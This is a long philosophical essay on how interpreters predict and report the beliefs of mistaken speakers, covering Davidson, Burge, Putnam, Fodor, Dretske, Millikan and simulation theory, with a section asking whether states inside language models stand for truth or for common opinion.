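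The truth about the disputed point can matter when the meaning of a word is in doubt. Davidson gives the example of a man who sees a ketch sail past and says to his friend, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a smaller second mast behind the main one, but it stands ahead of the rudder on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. The man may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more likely that he uses "yawl" differently from his friend and has made no mistake about the boat.

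Both explanations account for his calling this boat a yawl, but they lead to different predictions. If his friend asks where the second mast is, he will say "behind the rudder" if he misjudged it and "ahead of the rudder" if he only uses the word differently. His friend knows to consider both explanations because she knows the boat is a ketch. If she had also taken it for a yawl, she would have assumed that he believed the mast was behind the rudder, which would be wrong if he calls ketches yawls. (Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge have argued that a speaker's community also helps determine what such a word means.) In Ann's case, nobody doubts what "9:10" means, so this reason for needing the missed fact doesn't apply.

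Davidson's method also leaves open whether the beliefs that interpreter and speaker share are true. The interpreter matches Kurt's sentences with conditions that hold, but Davidson adds "in our own opinion", because the interpreter can rely only on her own view of which conditions hold. Two people who share an error can therefore interpret each other without difficulty, as Ann and her brother do.

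The shared error can even be about what a word means. In a review of Davidson's work, Jonathan Bennett describes a speaker who says "connive" when he probably means "conspire". The hearer still understands him, although the speaker is wrong about how the hearer normally takes the word and doesn't realise the hearer has noticed a mistake. A hearer who also thought "connive" meant "conspire" would have understood him straight away.

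### The omniscient interpreter

Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, explains that Davidson could not deny that people sometimes understand each other on the basis of shared false beliefs, but did deny that this could be the normal case. In 1983 Davidson defended this position by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence. This interpreter uses the same method as everyone else, and so finds the speaker "largely consistent and correct" by the interpreter's own standards. Because the interpreter's beliefs are all true, a speaker who mostly agrees with the interpreter must be mostly right. If so, two ordinary people can't share a set of beliefs that is mostly false.

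Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's Theism?*, objected that Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument works only if such an interpreter exists. Edward (2026), in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, sets out their objection and several answers to it. If an omniscient interpreter exists and interprets someone, Davidson's rules guarantee that the person's beliefs are mostly true. But if there is no such interpreter, we may learn nothing about how things are from knowing what one would have found. Similarly, a company with no auditor may have messy accounts that would be in order if it employed a strict one.

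Steven Reynolds answered that the interpreter's presence need not change anything else. He compared a world without an omniscient interpreter to an almost identical world that has one. A person has the same beliefs in both worlds, and the interpreter must find most of them true. Since the worlds hardly differ otherwise, most of those beliefs are also true in the first world. If this is right, the comparison with the auditor fails, because an auditor would change the accounts and the interpreter only observes. Anthony Brueckner suggested that the interpreter could exist in another possible world and still know everything about ours.

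Ludwig raised a difficulty that these answers do not remove. If Davidson may imagine an interpreter who is right about everything, a sceptic may imagine one who is wrong about most things. That interpreter would use the same method and find that we mostly agreed with it, so most of our beliefs would be false. Davidson needs a reason to rule out this second interpreter, but any good reason would already show that people can't be massively mistaken, making the omniscient interpreter unnecessary. Davidson came to regret the example, and wrote in 1999 that it "does not advance my case".

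According to Pritchard, Davidson's case rests instead on how beliefs get their content. When two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses, their beliefs are about the object that regularly causes those beliefs. As Davidson put it, "communication begins where causes converge". If this is right, people can't be systematically wrong in their simplest beliefs about the things around them.

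Even if this version succeeds, it limits only how much error people can share overall. Two medieval doctors who both believed that bleeding cured fevers could predict each other's advice, though neither knew what causes a fever. Their true beliefs about beds, knives and which patients felt hot were enough for them to understand each other. Ann and her brother share a much smaller error, so neither version of Davidson's argument shows that he can't interpret her.

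### The principle of humanity

Wilson's way of counting truths can miss an obvious error. Suppose that an inland train leaves Ann's station at 9:10 on Saturdays, and Ann says that her train leaves at 9:10 and that it goes to the coast. Only the first statement is true if "my train" means the inland train, and only the second if it means the coast train, so the count doesn't favor either reading. Yet anyone who knew about the old timetable would say that she means the coast train and has the time wrong.

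Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under this principle, interpreters assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as their own are. In Daniel Dennett's formulation, an interpreter should attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting that something is so. Anyone who looked up the coast train in last year's timetable would think that it left at 9:10, so an interpreter following the principle would attribute that false belief to Ann.

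A predictor who follows this rule needs to know what evidence the speaker had and be able to work out what the predictor would have concluded from it. In Ann's case, that means knowing which timetable she read and what it listed. As before, knowing the real departure time helps only if the predictor is unsure which timetable Ann read.

The principle works less well for speakers who reason differently from the interpreter. The pupil in the earlier subtraction example takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, but a teacher wouldn't, however carefully she imagined being in the pupil's place. She could include the pupil's age and patchy schooling in "those circumstances", but then she would need to know how children learn subtraction, and her own reaction would be little guide. The principle also doesn't help a listener who has no idea where Charles heard about Boadicea, because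 she can't say what she would have believed in his place. She can still use his other four statements to work out whom he means.

The two principles are closer in practice than this contrast suggests, because Davidson wanted interpreters to find as much agreement as possible while allowing for social conditioning and explainable errors, not simply to count truths. An interpreter who follows that advice and knows about the old timetable will also find that Ann is wrong about the coast train.

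### Maximising knowledge instead of truth

Williamson has a more serious objection to counting truths. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, quotes Williamson's case of Emanuel, who wrongly thinks he can tell people's characters and life stories from their faces. Emanuel looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and makes a series of confident judgements about her. All of them are false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

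Suppose there are ten of these judgements, and that Emanuel also thinks "She is standing in front of me". The totals depend on whom "she" refers to:

| | If "she" is Celia | If "she" is Elsie |
|---|---|---|
| True judgements | 1 | 10 |
| Judgements that amount to knowledge | 1 | 0 |

Wilson's method selects Elsie by ten to one, which is clearly wrong, since Emanuel is talking about Celia, the woman he is looking at. Williamson proposes that interpreters should maximise the number of judgements that express knowledge. Emanuel knows that Celia is standing in front of him because he can see her. Even if his judgements were about Elsie, they would be true only by luck and so would not be knowledge.

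The obvious explanation is that Celia caused Emanuel's judgements and Elsie did not. Williamson agrees that such connections matter, but he wants to explain which ones matter and why. He argues that they matter when they are channels for knowledge. He also hopes his account will cover things that don't cause anything, such as numbers.

McGlynn accepts the point about causes but rejects the further step to knowledge. In one of his variations, Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror, so "She is standing in front of me" is false, and he makes no other judgement of that kind. Neither reading gives him any knowledge, so the principle provides no reason to prefer Celia, although "she" still seems to refer to her. This is strong evidence that the causal connection alone can determine what "she" refers to. McGlynn notes a possible reply, that interpretation should look for the best rule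 for "she" across many uses, but this would weaken Williamson's original example just as much.

Williamson, like David Lewis before him, uses an imagined interpreter to explain what gives a thought its content, not to describe how ordinary listeners work. But a predictor who adopted Williamson's rule would need to know how the speaker came into contact with things, whether through sight, reading or other people's reports. The predictor would also have to share some truths with the speaker, because nobody can consistently believe that someone knows something and that it is false.

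The shared truths don't include the train's departure time, which Ann gets wrong. Her belief about it is false, so it can't count as knowledge however one interprets her. Other things she knows, such as that there is a train to the coast and that it runs on Saturdays, link her words to that train. A predictor can know all of these things without knowing when the train leaves.

### Prediction without interpretation

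Charity, humanity and knowledge maximisation are all rules for understanding speakers, and predicting a speaker's words may not require understanding the speaker. Suppose someone who speaks no German has recorded Kurt for ten years. She knows that he nearly always says "regnet" after "Es" when there are drops on the window, so she can predict the word without knowing what it means. Davidson himself starts by granting that someone can know that a speaker accepts a sentence without knowing what it means or what the speaker believes. If a predictor could tell in advance which sentences Kurt would accept and when he would say them, she could predict his words without working out what they mean.

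Pritchard raises a similar objection to the omniscient interpreter, asking why a being that already knew what would make a speaker assent to each possible sentence would need a principle of charity. Ordinary interpreters need one because they don't know what is causing the speaker's words. A perfect predictor would already know this, so it could predict the speaker without charity.

The best reply is that no real predictor has a complete record, because people constantly say new things. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, that would leave 10²² sentences, far too many to learn one by one. A predictor therefore has to generalise to sentences it has not seen. To do this well, it has to learn how words combine, which statements tend to go together and in what circumstances people make them. Radical interpreters use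 the same patterns to work out what someone means.

Suppose someone asks Charles where Caesar met his wife. His five statements don't contain the answer. A listener who has understood him knows that he means Julius Caesar and that he thinks Caesar married Boadicea. She also knows that Caesar invaded Britain and that Boadicea was a British queen, so she can reasonably expect Charles to say "in Britain". Without those two facts, the listener would have little basis for this prediction, but knowing that Caesar's actual wife was Calpurnia doesn't help her.

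This reply makes it likely that a good predictor of new sentences will use much of the information that an interpreter would use, but it doesn't prove that the predictor must attribute beliefs to anyone. A system might predict "Britain" because the word often appears near both names, without keeping track of what Charles thinks. Gross's *Davidson, First-Person Authority, and the Evidence for Semantics* describes Davidson as asking what knowledge would be enough to understand a speaker. An answer to that question leaves open whether someone could predict the speaker's words in another way. Interpretationist philosophers would also ask whether the system's own behaviour makes sense when we attribute beliefs to it, but that is a different question from whether it has interpreted Charles.

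## How a speaker's surroundings fix what their mistaken words mean

Davidson thought that people's simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. Tyler Burge and Hilary Putnam argued for externalism, which gives surroundings a far wider role. On this view, what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the physical world and the language community around them, including features of both that the person has never learnt about. If they are right, someone could know everything going on inside a mistaken speaker and still not know what the mistake is about.

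### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

The best-known case comes from *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979). A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than cancer of the liver. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

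Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. Up to the moment he first tells the doctor, he has the same aches, hears and says the same words, and rehearses the same sentences in his head. But the doctors, dictionary writers and informed lay people there use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one he thinks he has in his thigh.

Burge concludes that only the first man falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh. In the second community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have any beliefs about arthritis. He believes he has the wider sort of ailment in his thigh, and he may well be right. Since the two men are alike inside, the difference between their beliefs must come from the people around them.

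According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Gabriel Segal objects that it is odd to say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. Segal suggests that the patient has a different concept and wrongly associates it with the word "arthritis". If so, the patient may be right about his thigh and wrong only about a word, like a man who calls ketches "yawls". The conversation with the doctor fits Burge's reading slightly better, because a man who had only mislabelled his illness might ask for its proper name, while Burge's patient asks what is wrong with him. But Burge made up the conversation, and a real patient could easily ask either question.

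Putnam's example, from 1975, concerns the physical world instead. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemical structure of water, a man called Oscar lives on Earth. Far away is Twin Earth, which is exactly the same except that its lakes and rain consist of a different substance, XYZ, that people can't distinguish from water. Oscar's duplicate there also says "water is wet", but Putnam argues that his word refers to XYZ and Oscar's refers to H₂O. Other philosophers extended the argument from the two men's words to their beliefs. (The duplicate can't be quite exact, because human bodies are mostly water, but Putnam had other examples, such as beeches and elms.)

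### Predicting the words and reporting the belief

Burge's two patients say "arthritis in my thigh" at the same moment. A predictor who gave those words a probability of 0.8 would have a log loss of 0.32 bits for either man. To predict what each patient will say, it seems enough to know how his thigh feels to him and how he has used the word "arthritis" so far.

Suppose a visitor from the second community meets the first patient and predicts his words perfectly. If she writes home, "He thinks he has arthritis in his thigh," then on Burge's view she still attributes the wrong belief to him, because in her language "arthritis" stands for the wider range of ailments.

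A reporter must therefore use the word with the meaning it has in the patient's community, but need not be able to define it. The patient's wife may also think that arthritis can spread to the thigh. She still reports his belief correctly when she says that he thinks he has arthritis there, because they both use their community's word. Oscar's neighbours could likewise say what he believed about water without knowing that it was H₂O. Only someone who knows that arthritis is confined to the joints, such as the doctor, can tell that the patient's belief is false. Attributing a belief therefore does not require knowing the fact the speaker has missed, even when the mistake is about what a word covers.

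### Narrow content and deference

Some philosophers think the two patients also share a kind of belief content called narrow content. It depends only on what a person is like inside, so any exact duplicate must have it too. The ordinary content that Burge describes is broad, because it also depends on the person's surroundings.

Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument for narrow content in 1987. He argued that people act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires, and that a thing's causal powers must lie within it. To compare the powers of two things, we have to consider them in the same circumstances. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not stronger than someone who can't lift that much on Earth. Exact duplicates therefore have the same causal powers. Since they can differ in broad content, another kind of content, narrow content, must explain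 what they do.

Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings, even when the causes at work are local. An organ whose function was to pump waste could be similar enough to a heart for a surgeon to swap them, but it would still be reasonable to count them as different organs. This is a good reply to Fodor's argument about how psychology should explain behaviour, but a predictor needs a much weaker claim than Fodor's conclusion. It needs only that the two patients will utter the same words in the same circumstances, which Burge assumes in his example.

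Narrow content is hard to define. One proposal is that it is a description, such as "the ailment that makes limbs ache and stiffen, and that people around here call 'arthritis'", but the meanings of "ailment" and "limbs" may also depend on the community. Fodor adopted another proposal, that narrow content is a rule that gives a belief's ordinary content in each environment. For the patient, the rule would give a belief about arthritis in the first community and a belief about the wider range of ailments in the second. Fodor admitted that such a content is hard to put into words, and he later abandoned the idea that psychology needs narrow content. But a predictor doesn't have to put narrow content into words as long as it can determine what the patient is disposed to say.

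Externalists can reply that the two patients will say different things once their doctors respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the patients Bert and Ernie. Bert's doctor corrects him, and Ernie's doctor doesn't. In McKinsey's retelling, the patient accepts the correction because he defers to the doctor about what the word means. He wanted his word to mean what doctors mean by it, so predicting the rest of the conversation seems to require knowing what doctors mean.

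How much this knowledge helps depends on when the predictor makes the prediction. Suppose a patient who has been told about joints has a 90% chance of asking what else might be wrong, and an uncorrected patient has no chance of asking this. Before the doctor speaks, a predictor who knows how Bert's community uses the word gives the question a probability of 0.9. One who thinks the two usages equally likely gives it 0.45. When Bert asks, their losses are 0.15 and 1.15 bits, so knowing the common meaning reduces the loss by exactly one bit. If they predict after the doctor's reply instead, both give 0.9 and have the same loss.

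Knowing the common meaning helps here, as knowing about the empty plate of cookies did, because the speaker is about to encounter the fact. Bert and Ernie are equally willing to defer. Ernie would also have given way if his doctor had mistakenly told him that the word applied only to joints. They share this deference as duplicates, so a defender of narrow content can include it. The externalist reply shows that someone predicting the whole conversation needs either the common meaning or the doctor's answer. It doesn't show that someone needs the common meaning to predict what Bert says when he walks in.

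### Two ways to report a belief

A *de dicto* report of someone's belief follows that person's own way of thinking, while a *de re* report names the object the belief is about. The difference matters when the person doesn't realise that two names stand for the same thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that Saul Kripke published in 1979. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe that London is pretty, which he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London and learns English from the people around him, without translating from French. He decides that the city is not pretty and says so in English, never realising that it is the one he used to call Londres.

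Suppose an English friend asks Pierre whether London is pretty. Someone who knows only his French opinion might report that Pierre believes, of London, that it is pretty. That is true, since London is the city he heard about in France, but it would lead us to expect him to answer "yes". If we followed his own thinking, we would report that he thinks the city he knows as Londres is pretty and the city he knows as London is ugly. We would then correctly expect him to answer "no".

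Pierre doesn't realize that Londres and London are the same city. A predictor who knows this, and assumes that the opinion he expresses in French carries over into English, will mispredict his answer in English. A predictor who shares Pierre's mistake, but knows his opinion of each supposed city, will predict his answers correctly in both languages.

Robert Stalnaker argued that the world as Pierre sees it may depend on his surroundings just as much as the words we use to describe it do, so a report that follows a speaker's thinking need not give narrow content. Burge's case supports him, because Burge was concerned with reports that follow the patient's own thinking. No one would say that the patient thinks he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, even though that is what arthritis is. The report has to use "arthritis" because that is how the patient thinks of his illness, but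 what it attributes to him depends on how his community uses the word.

### What a predictor's own state stands for

The same difficulty arises for whatever is going on inside the predictor. Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that switches on when the model reads "Paris is in France" and stays off when it reads "Paris is in Spain". The state might stand for "true", but it might also stand for "widely believed". The two usually go together, and only unusual sentences separate them:

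| Sentence | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes |
| Venus takes longer to turn once than to go round the Sun | yes | no |

If the state also switches on for the Great Wall, we could say that it stands for "true" and is wrong, or that it stands for "widely believed" and is right. We could even say that it stands for "true or widely believed", which would make it right about both the Great Wall and Venus. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In the usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a person sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. We want to say that the person's inner state stands for "dog" and is wrong, but we need a reason not to say that it stands for "dog or fox" and is right.

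On the simplest causal theory, a state stands for whatever switches it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this leaves no room for error, because anything that switched the state on would be part of what it stood for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation for machine learning has to face this problem. The problem is also practical, because a probe that researchers train to detect truth in a model may be detecting common opinion.

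In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state stands for what it reliably indicated while the creature was learning. In his strict sense, a state indicates something only if, in the right background conditions, the thing is certain to be there whenever the state occurs. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil real dogs in good light until a state in the pupil responds to dogs. If a fox later triggers that state, the pupil has made a mistake, because the state still stands for dogs.

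Fodor objected that there is no clear line between learning and having learnt. He also pointed out that a fox would have triggered the state if the pupil had seen one the day before the lessons ended, so the pupil might just as well have learnt "dog or fox".

Fodor's first complaint has less force against a language model, whose developers know when training stopped. But Dretske's theory does not favour "true" as the meaning of the state in a model that has only learnt to predict text. No teacher kept the sentence about the Great Wall out of the training texts. It probably appeared there many times, and training rewarded the model for continuing it as the writers did. If the state was already active for popular falsehoods during training, it never indicated truth in Dretske's strict sense. "Widely said" fits better, although not every common statement is sincere and some common beliefs rarely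 appear in print.

Dretske later held that a state stands for what it has the *function* of indicating. But he saw two ways to describe the function of the tiny magnets in his bacterium. If their function is to indicate water without oxygen, they get it wrong when a bar magnet is held over the water, but if it is to indicate the direction of nearby magnetic north, they are still right. For a system that learns only from text, common opinion is like the magnetic field, because the system detects anything more distant through it.

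He answered that a creature's state can stand for the distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. A predictor might learn to switch its state off for the Great Wall by reading an astronaut's report, or by comparing the wall's width with the distance to the Moon. The more such ways it can learn, the less plausible it is that the state stands for any one of them. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list of ways is finite, and the state might stand for "whatever is on that list". This objection applies at least as well to a model whose settings no longer change after training, unless what it picks up from the text in front of it counts as learning.

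Fodor's own solution was that foxes set off the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still set it off even if foxes no longer did. He called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a state stands for the cause on which the others depend.

On Fodor's theory, the state of a predictor that simply follows what people say seems to stand for "widely said" rather than "true". The truth can affect the state only through common statements, and the state would go on following those statements if they stopped matching the facts. However, critics have used much the same reasoning to argue that, on this theory, a person's "dog" state would stand for the way dogs look, since dogs affect people only through their appearance. People do think about dogs, so this counts against the theory and makes what it implies about the predictor less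 reliable.

Suppose instead that a predictor treats common opinion as evidence of truth. After reading the astronaut's report, it switches its state off for the claim that the Great Wall is visible, but still expects most people to make that claim. Popular falsehoods then set off its state only because popular statements are usually true, so on Fodor's theory the state stands for "true". If a predictor couldn't distinguish true statements from popular ones at all, the theory wouldn't settle what its state stands for. Critics illustrate this problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. Neither mineral could set off the "jade" state unless the other could too, so neither link was more basic.

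Ruth Millikan explains what an internal state stands for by looking at the system that uses it, which she calls the state's consumer. A frog snaps at small dark things moving past its eyes. Its prey-catching system survived in earlier frogs because there was sometimes food where they snapped, so she holds that the frog's visual state stands for food. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies her approach to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call stands for a leopard and the second for an eagle, because running into trees would help the monkeys survive a leopard and looking up would help them survive an eagle.

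On Millikan's theory, the consumer in a language model would be whatever part turns the state into probabilities for the next word. Training kept this arrangement because it lowered log loss. When the state switches on for the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, it lowers the loss whenever the next writer repeats the myth, and for this use the state only has to match what people say. But if the model also uses the state to predict what astronauts will report seeing, it will do better when the state matches the facts. What the state stands for therefore depends on which use led training to keep it, and a model could have one state for truth and another for common opinion.

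Paul Pietroski invented a case that challenges this approach. Creatures called kimu develop a state that responds to red. They enjoy red things and climb a hill every morning to see them, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. Since the state survived only because it kept the kimu safe, it stands for the absence of snorf on Millikan's theory, and she accepts this. Pietroski thinks it stands for red, because the kimu would walk over to a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf. By the same reasoning, a state that follows the truth whenever truth and common opinion differ would stand for truth, even if training had kept it only because it usually helped to match people's words. Researchers can carry out Pietroski's test without having to reconstruct how training shaped the state.

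### Truth as a means to prediction

Function-based theories apply to language models only if training can give a model's states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that it can, because training keeps settings that reduce prediction error much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts a model's settings towards lower loss. They add that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, such as the next part of a physics textbook. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), where they note that people came to track the truth in some matters because it was useful, even though evolution favoured reproduction rather than truth.

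This is a good reply to the claim that a system trained on words can't represent anything else. It doesn't show that a particular state represents truth, because what is true and what the writer says are nearly always the same in a physics textbook. On subjects where most writers are wrong, a system can predict their words better by following common opinion than by following the facts.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises two conditions that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have proposed for a model's states to refer to things in the world. The states must stand in suitable causal or informational relations to those things, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the two philosophers relied mainly on the later stage of training, in which people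 rate a model's answers, and thought that prediction alone could be enough only in limited domains. Ratings can reward truth directly when the raters know it. But a rater who believes the myth about the Great Wall will reward a model for repeating it, so we still have to choose between "true" and "believed", except that the relevant beliefs are now the raters' rather than the public's.

The appeal to history has an odd consequence for "Swampman", Davidson's 1987 example of a physical duplicate of a person that comes into being by accident. Most function-based theories imply that Swampman's inner states represent nothing, at least at first, because they were never selected for anything. Similarly, an accidental copy of a trained language model would give every word the same probability as the original, but on these theories its states would represent neither the truth nor common opinion. Fodor's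 theory avoids this result because it makes representation depend only on which links currently depend on which others, and these dependencies would be the same in the copy.

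## Predicting a mistaken mind by using one's own

Under the principle of humanity, interpreters ask what they would think in the speaker's place. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each argued that people predict one another in much this way in everyday life. This view is known as simulation theory, and Alvin Goldman soon became one of its most influential defenders. Heal compares the method to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. If the model behaves like the real aircraft, engineers can measure what it does instead of calculating everything from aerodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) says that "we are the model" when we predict other people, so we don't have to build one.

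### Reasoning from someone else's beliefs

Suppose Ann's friend asks her when they should leave the house on Saturday, and the station is a twenty-minute walk away. To predict her answer by simulation, someone pretends to believe that the train leaves at 9:10 and to want to catch it. He then works out when to leave, just as he would for a trip of his own, and gets 8:50. Because he is only pretending, he attributes this conclusion to Ann instead of acting on it, and predicts that she will say "8:50". Simulation theorists call this running one's reasoning off-line.

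Goldman, Gordon and Heal disagree on some details. Goldman thinks the simulator has to look inward to identify what kind of state he has reached, and then judge that Ann is in that state. Gordon thinks looking inward is unnecessary. The simulator imagines being Ann and asks about the trains, not about her mind, because "reporting O's beliefs is just reporting what is there" from O's point of view. Heal limits simulation to thoughts that follow intelligibly from other thoughts, so a simulator can predict what Ann will conclude from a timetable, but not what a drug will do to her mood.

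Simulation doesn't determine which beliefs the predictor should start from. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, describes a man who stops at his gym early on a Monday, forgetting that it is a national holiday, and finds it closed. Nobody can see him forget, and he feels nothing when he does. Anyone who pretends it is an ordinary Monday will correctly predict that he will go to the gym. But they need some reason to think he has forgotten the holiday, and knowing that it is a holiday doesn't give them one.

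Sometimes the predictor doesn't need to pretend. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) point out that the easiest way to predict what a colleague will get for 123 + 456 + 789 is to do the sum oneself. They call this actual-situation simulation. Ann's brother can do the same by looking in his own copy of the old timetable, believing what it lists, and expecting Ann to say the same thing. The method predicts a mistake only if the predictor makes it too. To share the situation of a man whose herbalist has convinced him that ginseng increases sexual potency, the predictor must believe the herbalist as well as visit him.

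### What a simulator has to keep out

A simulator keeps some of his own beliefs when he imagines having another person's. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who imagines believing that Rome is in France. Because he really believes that people in France speak French, he concludes in his imagination that people in Rome speak French. Similarly, the person simulating Ann uses his own belief that the walk takes twenty minutes. According to the encyclopedia, simulation theorists hold that people attribute their own beliefs to others by default and adjust them only when they notice a relevant difference. To make that adjustment, they have to keep some of their own beliefs out of the simulation, which is called quarantine.

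Suppose two people know that Ann used the old timetable and that it lists 9:10. One of them also knows that the train now leaves at 9:40. He has to replace that time with 9:10 and exclude anything that depends on it, such as the thought that leaving at 8:50 means waiting half an hour on the platform. If he mistakenly reasons from 9:40, he will predict that Ann will say "9:20". The other person doesn't know when the train leaves now, so she pretends to believe 9:10 and works out 8:50 without having to exclude another time.

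A simulator who knows the new time may let that knowledge affect his simulation one time in ten. If he allows for this by assigning a probability of 0.9 to "8:50" and 0.1 to "9:20", he loses 0.15 bits when Ann says "8:50". If it affects his simulation half the time and he assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, he loses 1 bit. A simulator with no view on the time can be certain of "8:50" and lose nothing. So once the predictor knows what Ann believes, the fact she missed can only make this simulation worse. It can still help him decide what to pretend, for example when he isn't sure which timetable she read.

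Quarantine requires the simulator to have a view on the missed fact, but that view doesn't have to be right. The neighbour who is mistakenly sure that the train leaves at 9:25 has to keep that time out of the simulation just as carefully as if it were correct. Doubts can also affect the simulation. A simulator who has heard that the train times have changed, but not how, may wrongly predict that Ann will say she needs to check.

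### Predicting from a theory of minds

The main rival account is the theory-theory, which holds that people predict one another from general beliefs about how minds work. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, describe these beliefs as a stored body of information, or possibly misinformation, about psychology. One such belief might be that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. Most people couldn't state these beliefs, much as they couldn't state the rules of their own grammar. Some theory-theorists think children work out the theory from evidence, as scientists do, while others think much of it is innate.

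A theory-theorist would explain the prediction about Ann with rules. People tend to believe what they read in timetables, they use their beliefs to plan, and they usually tell friends what they have planned. The predictor applies these rules to the fact that Ann read 9:10 in the old timetable. None of the rules involves the time the train actually leaves. That time helps only if the predictor doesn't know what Ann read, and then only with another rule, such as that people who look something up usually get it right.

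A theory user may also need to quarantine his own knowledge. He thinks of 9:10 as Ann's belief from the start, but he must still work out what else she believes, and no one could list it all. Stich and Nichols imagine that, during Bill Clinton's presidency, Nichols has to predict who Stich would think was president if Clinton died, which the two have never discussed. A theory about inference can yield the answer "Al Gore" only if Nichols assumes that Stich knows Gore is vice president, and the obvious way to do that is to assume that Stich shares Nichols's beliefs. A predictor who fills the gaps this way can attribute his own knowledge to a speaker who lacks it, whether he uses a theory or a simulation.

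Daniel Dennett has argued that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do in the wind, his answer depends on what he knows about physics, and he sees no reason why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person needs physics to imitate a bridge because people are not like bridges, but two people who reason alike can reach the same conclusion from the same premises without a theory of reasoning.

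This reply works for Ann, whose reasoning is ordinary apart from one false premise, but not for the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher has to know that rule before she can imitate it, and the rule is a small piece of theory about how the pupil thinks.

### When imagining doesn't produce the right answer

Stich and Nichols argue that if people predict others by simulating them, gaps in their knowledge of psychology shouldn't matter. Someone who predicts from a theory will go wrong wherever the theory is incomplete or mistaken. But a simulator pretends to have the other person's beliefs and uses his own mind to reach a prediction. If his mind works like the other person's, he should get the right answer even about habits of mind he has never heard of, just as a model aircraft can shake in a wind tunnel even if the engineer knows nothing about vibration.

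They then point to cases in which people get such predictions wrong. In several experiments, researchers gave some participants a mug and offered to buy it back, and gave others a choice between the mug and money. The owners typically held out for significantly more money. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler tested whether people could foresee this in themselves. They let participants examine a mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards they gave each participant a mug like it and offered to buy it. The participants now asked for more than they had predicted. Imagining the situation did not give them the right price, even though they were predicting their own minds only moments later.

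In a second example, Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more money to give it up than people who had been handed one. Viewers who watched a video of a man choosing his ticket did not predict a higher price than viewers who watched him receive one. This example is weaker because other researchers have questioned whether Langer's result can be replicated.

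One reply is that the simulations started from the wrong inputs. Stich and Nichols themselves give the example of someone predicting whether a devout Catholic will accept a job at a hospital that performs abortions. If the predictor wrongly thinks that all devout Catholics expect to go to Hell for working there, the simulation will start from a belief that the Catholic doesn't have. In Heal's example, a correct simulation doesn't affect the final prediction, because a friend who knows the person well expects her to do the opposite. Stich and Nichols accept both points and withdraw their claim that a simulator's beliefs about psychology can't influence the result. But they know of no mistaken belief that would explain the experiments, and Heal also thought such an explanation unlikely.

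Heal relies instead on her restriction to intelligible thinking. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so a simulator has no reason from which to infer the owner's stronger wish to keep it. Stich and Nichols object that she stretches "intelligible" to fit whatever people predict well. They compare the mug with a story about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's left only five minutes before they arrived. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked who would be more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees. If they are right, it still isn't obvious that his reaction is more reasonable than the mug owner's.

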